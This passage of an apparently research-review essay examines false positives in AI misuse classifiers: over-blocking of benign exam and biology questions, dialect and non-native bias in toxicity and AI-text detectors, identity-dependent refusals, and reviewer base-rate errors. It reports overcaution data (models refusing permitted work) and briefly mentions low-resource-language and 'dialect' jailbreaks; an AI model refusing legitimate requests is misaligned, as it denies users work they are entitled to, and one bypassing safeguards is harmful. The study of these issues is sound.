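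The study has no harmful requests for comparison, so it can't show whether the models refused attackers any more often than students. It also counted refusals by searching for typical phrases and included vague, generic answers in the count. Jordan found that a simple phrase search can overcount or undercount refusals. It put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 33% when careful judging gave 21%, and Claude Opus 5's at 7% when judging gave 11.5%. The study tested models from 2024, so its exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

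### Exam questions and Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a developer publishing as seconds0 tested the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 with ordinary exam questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test long used on language models. The prompt asked only for the letter of the correct answer. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

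| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes. The block was plainly a false positive by the harm standard, but probably not by the policy standard, because Fable 5's biology block is deliberately broad.

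The samples are small. At 95% confidence, 15 blocks out of 15 are compatible with a true block rate as low as 78%, and none out of 45 with a rate as high as 8%. The developer's report highlights that the safeguards blocked school biology more often than virology, 15 times against 11, but this difference could be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten if the two subjects had the same true rate. The probe was also run before Anthropic retuned the classifier in August, so it describes the system near its launch.

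According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 the GPQA Diamond test, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the safeguards had blocked, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. The difference implies that the safeguards blocked well over a third of the test. Yet the same change lowered Fable 5's score on the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so people comparing models by that index would not see how much science the safeguards blocked.

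### From a test score to real use

Controlled tests can show how often a system wrongly refuses a particular kind of harmless request. If they include matched versions of a request, they can also show which feature caused the refusal. Records of ordinary traffic can't show either as well, because nobody knows for certain what the users wanted.

Controlled tests can't show precision in use. In BioTIER, Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% of harmful prompts and 21.3% of benign ones. Harmful prompts make up 73% of the test, so about 93% of its refusals there were correct. If only 1 in 1,000 real biology requests were harmful, the same refusal rates would mean that 0.4% of refusals were correct.

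The 21.3% wouldn't carry over to real use either, since it depends on the mix of benign prompts. Opus 4.7 usually refused 35% of the benign prompts close to dangerous subjects, which make up 42% of BioTIER's benign set, and 8% of the others. If the close ones made up only 5% of real benign biology requests, the overall false-positive rate would be about 10%. Weighting every prompt equally counts a question that ten people ask each year as much as one that ten million ask. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers consider how often legitimate users make a request when deciding whether to refuse it, but a list of prompts doesn't include that information.

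Controlled tests also can't show who asks these questions. Experts wrote most of the biology prompts, and amateurs may phrase the same questions quite differently. Other experiments do vary the writer's style or identity. Because a single prompt has no account history, these tests can't measure what happens to someone who gets flagged every week.

These tests include almost no hobbies. The closest are 25 XSTest questions about activities such as boxing and video games. The original Llama 2 fully refused 24 of them and partly refused the other. Even without its original instructions, it would not help a user beat their partner at checkers. The later tests cover academic subjects and professional work. BioTIER's 24 benign themes resemble university subjects, the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal come from research papers, and the cybersecurity prompts come from students training for a career.

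The same gap appears in training data meant to make models refuse less. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a training set with 18 types of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, including professional contexts, satire and religious questions, but no type for hobbies. Its filtering could also remove some of the most useful prompts. The first step discards any prompt that the guard model WildGuard classifies as harmful, and in LatchBio's test WildGuard wrongly flagged 11 of 40 routine biology tasks. The second discards any prompt that the model being trained doesn't properly answer. If that model refuses every question about old strychnine bottles, the training set will have no examples of how to answer them.

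Researchers could fairly easily test whether a classifier wrongly flags poison-bottle collectors. They could take real questions from collectors' magazines and meetings, ask a toxicologist to label them by the harm an answer could do, and write a second version of each about perfume bottles. They would also need some requests that a would-be poisoner might make while posing as a collector, because otherwise a classifier could get a perfect score by ignoring poison altogether.

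## Controlled tests: dialect, second-language writing and other matters of style

Two people can write the same thing in different kinds of English and get different scores from a misuse classifier. Most of the evidence comes from systems that look for abusive posts or AI-written essays, which outsiders can test more easily than the filters on chatbots. Both count as misuse classifiers because platforms forbid abuse and many schools forbid students from handing in a chatbot's work.

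### How a style becomes a risk signal

A classifier can learn to distrust a style without anyone intending it. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied a widely used dataset of 24,783 tweets from 2017, and its history shows how this happens:

1. The makers of the dataset searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech terms. Speakers of African-American English use some of those words often, so the search collected too many of their tweets, as Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber point out in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. It also missed their ordinary tweets without any listed word.
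2. Paid online workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. They called 77% of the tweets offensive.
3. The label and the dialect now went together. The correlation between "offensive" and a tweet's estimated probability of being in African-American English was 0.42.
4. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels. Among tweets that the workers had not called offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in African-American English and 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users.
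5. They then ran it on a collection of 56 million other tweets. On average, it gave tweets in African-American English a 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for the white-aligned ones.

The classifier was more accurate on African-American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), which is possible only if the test set contained very few harmless tweets in the dialect. Since its total error rate on the dialect was 5.7% and its false-positive rate was 46.3%, at most about 12% of the dialect tweets can have had a label other than "offensive". Treating the dialect as offensive therefore usually matched the labels in this dataset, and a developer who checked accuracy by group would not have noticed a problem.

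Sap and colleagues also tried some phrases on Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, though the two mean the same thing and speakers of the dialect don't find the second toxic.

Another problem is that training data may contain few harmless examples of rare styles. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses results from HateCheck, a 2021 test set of hateful and harmless sentences that share the same words. Four systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, but were right on only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted group now uses for itself. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the systems had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but few friendly uses of slurs. That seems plausible, although HateCheck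 didn't vary the training data to test it.

Training can introduce the same bias into chatbots. Developers use reward models to score possible answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models matched human preferences less accurately on texts in African-American English, by 4% on average.

### What annotators know and believe

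The labels themselves depend on what annotators know about the writer. Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of online workers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the instructions asked the third to consider the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African-American English:

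| What the workers had | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drop from 26.9% to 23.2% could be chance, but the other drops are too large for that. Since all three groups rated the same tweets, differences in how abusive the tweets were can't explain the change. But the experiment doesn't show which labels were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* also warns that such hints can reinforce annotators' biases instead of reducing them.

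Choosing different annotators may not solve the problem. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' race did not affect how toxic they considered posts in African-American English, but their scores on a scale of racist beliefs did. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the datasets that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber examined, yet a classifier trained on it still flagged tweets in African-American English as sexist twice as often as other tweets.

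### The same words from different writers

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained simple word-based classifiers on five datasets and ran them on tweets by two groups of users. The first group's language was typical of black Americans, and the second's of white Americans. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers put tweets from the first group in a harmful category more often. The largest gap was for "offensive", a label given to 17.3% of the first group's tweets and 6.5% of the second's.

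They then compared only tweets that contained a particular word. For one racial slur, in a spelling that many black speakers use casually, the gap in hate-speech flags reversed, with the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset flagging 58% of the black-aligned tweets and 65% of the white-aligned ones. Much of the original gap in hate-speech flags therefore came from how often each group uses the word. But for a common sexist insult, another classifier flagged 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, a wider gap than before, so a single word doesn't explain the whole difference. Subject matter may explain some of the rest. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found that some topics were both disproportionately common in African-American English and disproportionately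 labelled abusive.

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) examines "mock impoliteness", friendly insults that LGBTQ people use with one another to cope with hostility. The study ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity scorer. According to Sabadin and colleagues, a significant number of the accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

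This comparison is not controlled, because the accounts differ in subject as well as style. It also partly reflects what the tool measures. A white nationalist can be polite, so a tool that scores rudeness could rank the accounts this way even when working as intended. The flags would still be false positives by the harm standard. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) reports a related problem in newer language models.

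Like the classifiers of 2019, current guard models have trouble with harmless text that looks harmful. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse at ranking harmful messages above harmless look-alikes than individual native speakers were at telling them apart. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Sabadin and Harding work for a safety vendor, and the study doesn't test their preferred remedy, which is to recognise harmful behaviour instead of harmful words.

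An unfamiliar style can also make a system less likely to catch unsafe prompts. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data raised the share that got past a chatbot's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. A system that can barely process a language may flag almost nothing written in it, so its false-positive rate there can be very low even though it misses unsafe prompts.

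### Could the style really go with the harm?

The two 2019 studies of African-American English don't rule out one defence of these classifiers, that tweets in one dialect might really contain more abuse. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in any dialect, and Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber admit that real differences could explain some of their results.

Even if the defender is right, harmless black-aligned tweets can be flagged more often than harmless white-aligned ones. The paper introducing the largest of the five datasets estimates that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the category. The classifier trained on that dataset called 17.8% of black-aligned tweets and 8.0% of white-aligned tweets abusive. Suppose the true rates were 6% and 3%, and the classifier caught every case. It would still flag 12.6% of harmless tweets in the first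 group and 5.2% in the second. Yet its flags would be right about equally often for both groups (34% and 38%), as in Chouldechova's study of criminal defendants.

Some experiments can separate a real difference in base rates from biased labels, and others can't:

| Experiment | Can it tell them apart? |
|---|---|
| Compare how often two groups get flagged | No |
| Compare false-positive rates based on human labels | No, if the labels share the bias |
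| Give annotators more information about the writer | Partly: it shows that labels change, but not which are right |
| Rewrite the same message in another style | Yes, if the meaning stays the same |
| Use texts whose innocence is certain | Yes |

Another approach is to train a classifier to ignore the style and measure how much its performance drops. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained one to recognise toxic sentences while disregarding signs of African-American English. Its false-positive rate on the dialect fell substantially, and its overall performance hardly changed. If the dialect had been a good guide to abuse, ignoring it should have reduced performance more. This is encouraging, though an overall score can hide a loss of recall within a small group.

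### AI-text detectors and second-language writers

Detectors of AI-written text allow a cleaner test. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so in a test that uses only essays written before then, the base rate of AI use is practically zero for every group of writers. If the detector flags one group more often than another, the gap can't reflect a difference in cheating.

The best-known study is Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. It tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese education forum, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

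Liang and colleagues attributed the flags to low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict each next word. Language learners tend to use common words in predictable ways, much as chatbots do. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with a native speaker's vocabulary, the flag rate fell to 11.8%, and when it simplified the American essays, the rate rose to 56.7%.

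These rewrites show that word choice affects the detectors, but they are a strange test of false positives, because calling an essay AI-generated is partly correct once ChatGPT has rewritten it. The detectors flagged TOEFL essays least often when a chatbot had helped to write them. The two groups of writers also differed in age and assignment, and both samples were small.

Later work supports part of the finding. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. They stress the improvement since 2023, but that error rate would probably still matter to students whose teachers use the tool. Perplexity no longer seemed to explain the errors, since it barely correlated with Plagramme's scores.

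In Czech, Al Ali and colleagues found no consistent bias in three types of detector. Plagramme flagged 2% of a sample of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Czech learners' essays had higher perplexity than the native ones. Learners' smaller vocabulary makes their writing more predictable, but their grammatical mistakes make it less predictable. The mistakes apparently matter more in Czech because its word endings are complicated. A bias measured in one language may therefore not exist in another.

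A much larger study kept the author and content the same. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers, each in its original form and as corrected by a professional editor. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100%. Editing changed the rates in both directions:

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
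|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |

The choice of detector mattered far more than the editing. Rates near 100% suggest that some detectors' default thresholds don't suit academic prose. But the changes for MAGE, LastDE+ and Fast-DetectGPT are good evidence that style alone can affect whether text is flagged, because the same person wrote both versions about the same research. The detectors weren't consistently biased against learners' English, since polishing it lowered the flag rate for some and raised it for others. One of the three authors works for the editing company. The study covers publicly available detectors, not the main commercial ones.

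*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram had very low false-positive rates on old college-admissions essays when it counted only their "AI" label. If a school also counts GPTZero's "mixed" label and accepts its less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false-positive rate per essay rises about tenfold.

### Stated identity and football teams

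Chatbots can also react to what users say about themselves. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each following a short introduction from an invented user. ChatGPT wrote five introductions for each identity. The requests asked for political arguments or for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests. The researchers kept only the requests that the model refused for some users but not all.

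When asked for restricted information, the model refused women more often than men and Asian-Americans more often than other ethnic groups. It also tended to refuse requests for political arguments that the user would dislike. When asked for conservative arguments, it refused liberal users 76% of the time and conservative users 44% of the time. When asked for liberal arguments, it refused liberal users 40% of the time and conservative users 68% of the time.

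Refusals also varied with the American football team a user supported. The model refused a Los Angeles Chargers fan more often than a Philadelphia Eagles fan, by 5% on requests for restricted information, 7% on right-leaning requests and 10% on left-leaning ones. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a harmless interest changing how a system treats someone.

The Chargers result is weaker than the title suggests. One of the league's 32 teams has to rank highest, and each team had only five introductions. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, refusals of restricted information differed significantly between the sets, so a 5% gap may come from the particular introductions used. The political pattern is more convincing, because the choice of set made no significant difference on politics and the model treated fans of teams with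 more conservative supporters more like declared conservatives (a correlation of 0.42).

GPT-3.5 is now very old. In newer tests, the effect varies greatly between models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) added 15 social identities to its prompts, and for the identity "black" some models never refused while others refused 40% of the time. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey on abortion stigma as 627 invented people. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused at all. It refused at least once for 8.1% of the white personas and 75% of those whose race was "Other".

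*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested the effects of stated identity and dialect separately. Haq and Saldías gave two open models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on race, gender, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a line such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others gave the instruction in African-American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore. Qwen3-VL never refused. For Gemma 3, saying "Black" instead of "White" raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points.

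Haq and Saldías report that dialect, by contrast, made refusals almost disappear, and they call this a "dialect jailbreak". Their counts support a more modest conclusion. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright. The others were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and may often have reflected confusion about the prompts, which were unfinished sentences. Gemma gave 630 evasions to users who said they were black, 116 to prompts in African-American English and 95 to prompts in standard English with no stated identity. The dialect therefore drew slightly more evasions than plain standard English, and only Singlish, with 16, drew fewer.

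None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026. They show that a stated identity can change whether a model refuses, but not how often this happens to users of current chatbots.

### Autistic writers, fiction and hobby slang

There is little evidence on other unusual styles. Several autistic students and academics have described being falsely accused of using AI. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) checked whether this might be a pattern, using about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums. A detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of posts from the general ones. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

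The difference is statistically significant but small, and autism may not be the cause. Chambers and Kelley removed posts that mentioned autism from the general group, so the groups differed in topic as well as in who wrote the posts. Some posts date from after ChatGPT's release, and the detector is a 2019 tool for spotting GPT-2 text, so the result shows little about what a student would face today.

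For fiction, the closest study is *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024), which examines "whose stories won't be told" as schools and film-makers start to write with AI. It focuses on identity-related speech, so it doesn't show whether a filter mistakes a novelist's villain for a real threat.

There seem to be no published tests of hobby slang. The nearest equivalent is reclaimed slurs, which also have a harmless meaning within a group and an alarming one outside it. For example, a bottle collector might write "picked up two strychnines and an arsenic at the show". A researcher could compare its score with that of "bought two antique strychnine bottles and an arsenic bottle at the show". Both sentences describe the same purchase, so a higher score for the first would be a penalty for the shorthand.

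## Experiments on human reviewers who look for rare cases

The usual reply to low precision is that a person checks the flags before anything serious happens. In the worked case, reviewers would have to read 50,945 flagged conversations to find the 950 that are misuse. Psychologists have studied for decades how people search for rare things, such as cancers in breast scans or weapons in luggage. The experiments below did not use flagged conversations, so applying their results to misuse reviewers takes some guesswork.

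### Mistaking a flag for proof

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues questioned 60 Harvard medical students, residents and senior doctors, according to NEJM's *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice*. They asked how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, report that only 18% gave this answer, while 45% said 95%. When other researchers repeated the question in 2014, 14 of 61 people got it right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

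The people who said 95% apparently mistook the false-positive rate for the chance that a positive result is wrong. A reviewer who made the same mistake with the classifier in the worked case would start every review 99.5% sure that the user was guilty, when the right figure is 1.9%.

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky studied a related mistake, in which people neglect the base rate when they are given details about a person. They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, a description that justifies an estimate of 50% in the first group justifies 84% in the second. The groups' average estimates were 50% and 55%.

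When asked about a man with no description, both groups correctly used the base rate, answering 30% and 70%. But one of the five descriptions, of a capable and well-liked married man of 30, contained nothing relevant to his job, and the median answer for him was 50% in both groups. A flagged conversation also contains many details that have no bearing on whether the user means harm.

People seem to judge by resemblance instead. In another of the 1973 experiments, 114 psychology students read a sketch of "Tom W.", a tidy, unsociable man with a taste for science fiction, and ranked nine subjects by how likely he was to be studying them. Their ranking almost exactly matched another group's ranking of how much he resembled a typical student of each subject (a correlation of 0.97). More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, though a third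 group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. Someone asking about the residue in a strychnine bottle fits most people's idea of a poisoner, and a reviewer who judges by resemblance won't consider how rare poisoners are.

*The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996) argued that psychologists had exaggerated how much people neglect base rates. Koehler concluded from the literature that people almost always give base rates some weight, and give them more when they have learned them from experience. Even in the engineer experiment, the five-point difference was statistically significant. A published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), described his critique as persuasive but possibly overstated. For reviewers, his point about experience matters most, because someone who reads 200 flags a day will learn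 how many are correct only if somebody tells them how the cases turned out.

Without that information, their guesses could be far off. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family doctors estimated, before any test, how likely the patients in several case descriptions were to have a disease. For breast cancer, the median estimate was 10%, while the evidence-based figure was 0.2%.

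One remedy is to present the figures as counts, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) called "frequency formats" in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. In the worked case, a reviewer would read that the classifier flags 950 of 1,000 misuse conversations and 49,995 of 9,999,000 benign ones. These counts already include the base rate, so the reviewer only has to compare 950 with 49,995. According to Johnson and Tubau, about half of the answers were right with counts, compared with 16% with probabilities. Doctors did about as well in a later study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), with 46% correct.

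Half of the answers are still wrong. An operator could instead tell reviewers that about 2 in 100 flags are correct, but people who expect to find almost nothing tend to overlook what is there.

### Missing rare targets

People searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 by changing how often a target appeared in a visual search task. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

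Rarity also affects experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 scans in one session. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. A special session differs from a working day in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

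People can miss rare kinds of target even when targets in general are fairly common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who mostly sees attempted fraud might similarly overlook a rare conversation about a pathogen.

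The largest analysis so far, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated two possible causes of misses. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from other items, and the criterion is how much evidence the person wants before saying "target", much like a classifier's threshold. Rarity had no consistent effect on sensitivity, but it made people demand far more evidence, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Although the direction of this shift isn't in much doubt, its size is probably overestimated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

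A stricter criterion usually means fewer false alarms as well as more misses. So the low-prevalence effect, which is a concern in hospitals and airports, would protect most wrongly flagged users, because a reviewer who expects them to be innocent would tend to judge them innocent.

This also explains why the effect is hard to fix without side effects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that worked was adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer, but this also raised false alarms.

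### Widening the idea of a threat

A second line of research suggests the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to classify items one at a time. In the first of seven studies, 21 Harvard students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

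In the sixth study, 48 students judged 800 computer-generated faces on a scale from unthreatening to very threatening. As threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of those shown, students began to see threats in faces they had previously judged unthreatening.

The seventh study comes closest to reviewing conversations because its items were short texts. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to approve or reject 240 research proposals, as an ethics board would. Other people had rated many of the proposals as ethically ambiguous, including one to give people a plant that supposedly cures itching but in fact causes it. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

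In the dot experiments, the shift still occurred when Levari and colleagues told some students that blue dots would become rarer and asked others to stay consistent. Offering a $10 bonus to the five most consistent people made the shift about 30% smaller, by the study's estimate.

There is no correct answer to whether a computer-generated face is a threat, so these students weren't exactly making mistakes. But they treated similar items differently depending on what else they had recently seen. If a reviewer did that, a collector's chance of losing an account would depend on how much real misuse was in the queue that month.

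### Which error a reviewer is likely to make

The two effects would have very different results for the people under review. Suppose one reviewer requires strong evidence and confirms 70% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. Another defines misuse broadly and confirms 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones. These rates are invented, but the first reviewer's 30% miss rate matches that of the radiologists in the clinic.

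| Flags in the worked case | Reviewer who wants strong evidence | Reviewer with a wide idea of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse confirmed | 665 | 855 |
| Misuse cleared by mistake | 285 | 95 |
| Benign conversations confirmed as misuse | about 2,500 | about 10,000 |
| Share of confirmed cases that are misuse | 21% | 8% |

The second reviewer catches 190 more cases of misuse and wrongly confirms about 7,500 more benign conversations.

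Feedback seems to determine which of the two effects occurs, at least in simple tasks. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people do the dot task twice, once being told after each answer whether it was right and once not. Both times, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. The 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it.

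Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback, who see only their own answers, notice that they keep saying "no" as targets become rare, suspect that they are being too strict and begin to say "yes" more often. In their account, people with feedback become stricter because they also see their mistakes, most of which are false alarms when targets are rare. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had started with feedback kept their strict standard after the feedback stopped.

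Reviewers of conversations rarely find out what a user intended, so they are more like the people who got no feedback. They also classify texts that often have no clear answer, as did the students who judged research proposals. For both reasons, widening is probably the greater risk for borderline conversations.

There is less evidence for widening, and the effect may not extend to skilled work. Caruso and colleagues describe two recent studies with more realistic tasks, one on spotting road hazards and the other, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, on recognising cancerous blood cells. In both, people became stricter with feedback, but removing it did not reliably make them more lenient about what counted as a target. The blood-cell study found this pattern in both experts and novices.

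The feedback reviewers get usually reveals only one kind of error, such as a false positive after a successful appeal or a miss after a news report about an attack. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment on breast scans in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people call too many scans cancerous. A manager who circulates every missed case but no wrongful bans could have the same effect on a review team.

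Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between tasks with short time limits, longer limits and none, though they note that tasks with strict deadlines also tend to be easier in other respects. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, people stopped searching sooner when targets were rare. A reviewer who stops searching a long conversation too soon might miss a dangerous request near the end, or the earlier messages about a bottle show that explain the question about strychnine.

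A pre-filtered queue should reduce misses because it contains a higher share of real misuse than ordinary traffic. In the worked case, the classifier raises that share from 0.01% to 1.9%, which is still as low as in most of the laboratory studies, where targets usually appeared in 2% to 5% of trials. The two-stage system described earlier could raise it to about 15% if the stages made independent errors. Judging by the trend in Caruso and colleagues' data, going from 2% to 15% would shrink the criterion shift by about 0.7 standard deviations, or more than a third.

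But the filter also removes the easy cases. The benign conversations that remain look like misuse, and the changes in judgement that Levari and colleagues observed were on ambiguous items. The mix can also change while users' behaviour stays the same. If an operator lowers the classifier's threshold, more harmless conversations enter the queue, real misuse becomes a smaller share of it, and reviewers may start to judge borderline conversations differently.

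### Relying on the classifier's verdict

A misuse reviewer also knows that a classifier has already flagged each conversation as suspicious. Some reviewers may add no information because they simply agree with the classifier, as some officials did with faulty fraud scores, or because they learn to dismiss its flags, as Axelsson expected of security officers.

AI tools for clinicians have been less effective in use than theory predicts, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. The project set out to test whether the rarity of disease is part of the reason. This was only a hypothesis, but Caruso and colleagues do list AI cues and computer-aided detection among the factors that affect the low-prevalence effect.

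An operator could measure how much its reviewers rely on the classifier's verdict by mixing unflagged conversations into the queue, showing the verdict on only a random half of all the conversations, and comparing decisions made with and without it. The labelling experiments on dialect showed that such information can change people's decisions. But the extra conversations would make misuse rarer in the queue, which might cause reviewers to miss some of it.

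A language model can also act as the second reviewer. If it judges each conversation with no memory of the previous ones, it can't drift as the students did. But it may make the same mistakes as the first classifier, as the two monitors of hijacked agents seem to have done.

### Recognising an unfamiliar hobby

A reviewer would need to know that poison-bottle collecting exists and what collectors normally ask about to clear a collector with confidence. It would also help to know how rarely a flag on the topic is correct. If the classifier flags 60% of collectors' benign conversations, as in the earlier example, false positives outnumber true positives by about 63 to 1.

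None of the experiments above tested whether this knowledge helps. They did compare experts with novices, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how far rarity shifted the criterion. But those experts were radiologists and airport security officers, who train to recognise the target. A misuse reviewer with similar training would know what a poisoner might ask but might never have heard of bottle collecting.

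The Tom W. experiment suggests why that gap could matter. The students could compare Tom W. with the typical student in each of nine listed subjects. A reviewer who doesn't know about the hobby has no harmless type of person to compare the collector with, so "poisoner" may be the best match available. Knowing about the hobby might also help a reviewer catch an impostor, who would ask about the strychnine but perhaps not about who made the bottle.

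## Field evidence: misuse classifiers on public AI systems

Controlled tests can't show how often a working chatbot flags ordinary people. The companies that run chatbots have that information, and Anthropic has published some of it. Its figures measure different things, though, so comparing them directly can be misleading.

### What a refusal rate shows

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are safeguards trained from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The first version raised Claude's refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for a newer, two-stage version.

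A refusal rate isn't a false-positive rate, because some of the refused requests may really be misuse. But it does set a limit. If safeguards refuse 0.05% of all traffic, and nearly all traffic is benign, they can't be wrongly refusing much more than 0.05% of benign requests. Going further requires a base rate. With the figures from the worked case (misuse in 1 of 10,000 conversations and a recall of 95%), the two refusal rates would mean this:

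| Share of traffic refused | Refusals in 10 million conversations | Correct refusals | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
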